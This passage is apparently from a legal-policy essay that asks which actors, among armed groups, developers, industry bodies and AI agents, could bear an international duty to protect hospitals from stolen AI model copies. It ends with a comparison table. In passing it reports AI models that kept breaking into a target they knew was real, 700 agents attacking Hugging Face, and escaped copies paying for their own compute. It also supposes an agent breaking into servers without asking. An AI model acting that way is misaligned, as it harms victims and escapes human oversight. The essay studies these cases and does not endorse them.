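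Some lawyers reply that a group with international duties must have at least a limited international personality. But if having a duty is enough to give a group personality, a lack of personality cannot be a reason to deny that the group has a duty. The reply uses the same circular definition, so it does not support the objection.

Some of an armed group's duties are hard to assign to individual fighters. Caring for the wounded, for example, takes medics, transport and orders, which the group has to organise. Enforcement does fall largely on individuals, since international courts try commanders and not their organisations. But dozens of armed groups have signed pledges against landmines with Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation, which suggests that a group can understand a duty and undertake to follow it.

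Common Article 3 binds an armed group only if it is organised. It does not apply to a riot, so the example of armed groups does not show that just any collection of people can have duties. Judges look for a command structure, a headquarters, and the ability to plan operations and speak with one voice. These tests closely resemble Erskine's five features. The law no longer requires the duty-holder to have legal personality, but it still requires that the duty-holder can know and act.

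The international community has no command structure, so it would fail these tests. A residual duty for AI would also need a text in which governments impose it, as they did in Common Article 3.

### Companies and industry bodies

R, the developer with the only working detector, easily meets all three requirements. It has staff who can read a warning, engineers who can act on it, and money to pay for a failure. It is a legal person in domestic law. The dispute is about whether international law can impose duties on it directly.

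Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies, takes the traditional view that international law does not bind companies directly. Two recent cases make that view less certain, though neither would help C much.

In *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2016), foreign shareholders in the company that provided water and sewerage services in Greater Buenos Aires sued Argentina before an investment tribunal after the concession collapsed. Argentina counterclaimed that the investors had violated the human right to water by failing to make the investments they had promised. The tribunal rejected the idea that companies by nature cannot have international obligations. It reasoned that companies could hardly claim rights under an investment treaty while insisting that international law did not apply to them. It held that companies, like everyone else, must not engage in activities aimed at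 destroying human rights.

Argentina still lost its claim, because the tribunal found that the investors' obligation to supply water came from the concession contract and that international law placed the duty to provide water on the state. By this reasoning, R must not help destroy the patients' rights, but it has no international duty to rescue them.

In *Nevsun v. Araya* (2020), Eritrean refugees sued a Canadian mining company in British Columbia. They said that Eritrea's compulsory national service had forced them to work at a mine in which Nevsun had a majority stake. The company asked the courts to throw out the claims based on customary international law, arguing in part that this law did not apply to companies. The Supreme Court of Canada refused by five votes to four. It thought international law had developed enough that the claims might succeed and should go to trial.

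The parties settled later that year, before any trial. The Supreme Court had decided only that the argument was not hopeless, not that Nevsun was liable. The claims also concerned forced labour, slavery and similar abuses, which are acts a company must not commit. American law is less generous to such plaintiffs. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue foreign companies under the Alien Tort Statute, which foreign victims of human rights abuses had often used.

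Both decisions make it easier to believe that international law could give R a protective duty, but neither creates one. The missing element is a rule imposing the duty, which a domestic legislature could enact without settling whether companies are international persons.

**Industry bodies.** An incorporated industry body, such as the non-profit Frontier Model Forum, has legal personality, so it can sign contracts, employ engineers and appear in court. But it lacks a mandate, because its members have agreed to share some information but have not given it the power to take R's detector and use it for C.

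The oil industry shows what a mandate could look like. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, four large oil companies set up the Marine Well Containment Company, which keeps equipment for capping leaking wells in the Gulf of Mexico. Other operators can become members or pay for access. American regulators require companies drilling in deep water to show that they have access to such equipment.

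A similar organisation for AI could hold detection tools and have a contractual duty to use them whenever a member lost a model. It would be able to learn of the loss, act on it and be held responsible if it failed to act. Whether C's hospitals could demand help would still depend on the contract's terms, because a contract between developers does not automatically give outsiders that right. D would also have to be a member, unless the contract covered models lost by non-members.

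### AI systems

An AI agent might be the first to notice an AI model's attack on the hospitals, and it could respond faster than any person. Giving the agent a duty may still seem strange, since the attacker is also an AI. Recent proposals disagree about whether the law should impose duties on AI agents at all.

Under section 4 of the Future of Life Institute's 2026 model bill, an AI model could not bear legal responsibility, hold rights, own property, make contracts or be a party to a lawsuit. The reason given in the bill's findings is that every catastrophe caused by a model results from decisions by the people who designed, trained and released it. Section 4 would also bar the developer from defending itself by claiming that its model had acted autonomously, had behaved contrary to its design or had intentions of its own.

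*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes making AI agents *legal actors*. The law would attribute an agent's actions to the agent and impose duties on it, but would not have to give it rights. The paper argues that rights and duties are separable. The law protects young children and people in comas without expecting them to perform an adult's duties, so it could also impose duties on something that has no rights. An ordinary knife is not to blame for a stabbing, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

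Enslaved people are a troubling historical precedent for duties without rights. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this precedent and firmly reject slavery as a model. They also accept that people may be strongly tempted to give AI agents rights once those agents become important in society. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critique, offers a less troubling precedent in Spain's entities without legal personality. But people run those entities and can answer for them, so the comparison is weakest for an agent that nobody controls.

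#### Can an AI agent know, act and answer?

Erskine wrote in 2024 that AI systems were not yet moral agents because they lacked what she calls "reflexive autonomy". O'Keefe and colleagues set a lower standard, requiring only that an agent be able to reason about the law and adjust its behaviour. They answer the objection that software cannot have intentions by arguing that an intention may largely consist of a plan to bring something about, and that courts already infer human intentions from outward evidence.

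The incidents of 2026 suggest that today's models do not reliably meet even the lower standard. The Claude models that recognised that their target was real and kept going apparently had enough information to comply with a duty not to break in, but did not comply.

It is also unclear who would hold the duty. The law could treat the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face as one actor, as 700, or as a group with 700 members. Companies also merge and split, but they do so far less often than agents can, and they leave records.

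Answering for a failure is the hardest requirement for an AI agent to meet. It has no money to pay compensation, and deleting one copy may leave others running. Somebody else has to answer for the failure, so it is unclear what a duty on the agent would add.

#### What the duty would add

*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe 2025) gives reasons for imposing real legal duties on AI agents. The alternative is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. That comparison may not work when an agent copies itself or deals with hundreds of people at once. It also does not work for new laws that apply only to AI, since no human could break them.

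His most practical reason concerns liability. An employer who is not at fault is liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee has done something wrong. Suppose R's agent carelessly disables a hospital in B while searching for the copies. If the agent had a duty of care, the victims could sue R much as they would sue a careless driver's employer, without having to prove that R's managers were careless too.

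That is an advantage for ordinary accidents, but it matters less for catastrophes if the law already makes developers strictly liable, as the Future of Life Institute proposes.

These reasons mostly concern harm done by the agent itself. A duty to protect strangers from another company's model is riskier. A legal duty to save C's patients might lead R's agent to break into the servers in B without asking anyone. A safer rule would require the agent to alert a responsible person at R, who could then warn C. But the law can achieve this by requiring R to build and monitor an alert system, so a separate protective duty on the agent adds very little as long as R runs it.

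The duty seems most useful where no human is in charge, for example if a copy of D's model had escaped and was paying for its own computing power. But then nobody could make the copy comply. Thieves might train the obedience out of a stolen copy. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to design agents to follow the law, which is sensible, but in practice this is a duty on D before the loss.

*Treaty-Following AI* applies a similar idea internationally. States would deploy agents designed to refuse actions that break a chosen treaty. The paper considers legal personality for these agents unnecessary and possibly counterproductive, and proposes that their actions count as those of the state that deploys them. Holding the state responsible would suit C better than placing a duty on the agents. If E had joined a treaty on AI emergencies, its agents might start tracing the copies within seconds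 of C's request, and if they failed, C could complain to E.

### The candidates compared

The table applies the three requirements to a duty to protect C's patients from the stolen copies. A candidate that meets all three could hold such a duty, but someone would still have to impose it.

| Candidate | Legal personality | Can it know? | Can it act? | Can it answer for a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
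| International community | None established | Only through its members or the UN | Only through its members or the UN | No |
| United Nations | Yes, in international law | Yes | Yes, unless its members block it | Weakly, because of its immunity |
| Coalition of the willing | None of its own | Yes, through its members | Yes, while it lasts | Only its members can |
| Organised armed group | Disputed or limited | Yes | Yes, where it has people or territory | Mostly through its commanders |
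| Developer R | Yes in domestic law; contested in international law | Yes | Yes, with its detector | Yes, in domestic courts |
| Incorporated industry body | Yes in domestic law | Yes, if its members share information | Only within its mandate | Yes, under domestic law and its contracts |
| AI agent | None | Sometimes, but not reliably | Yes, with the tools and access it has | No; its developer or operator must |
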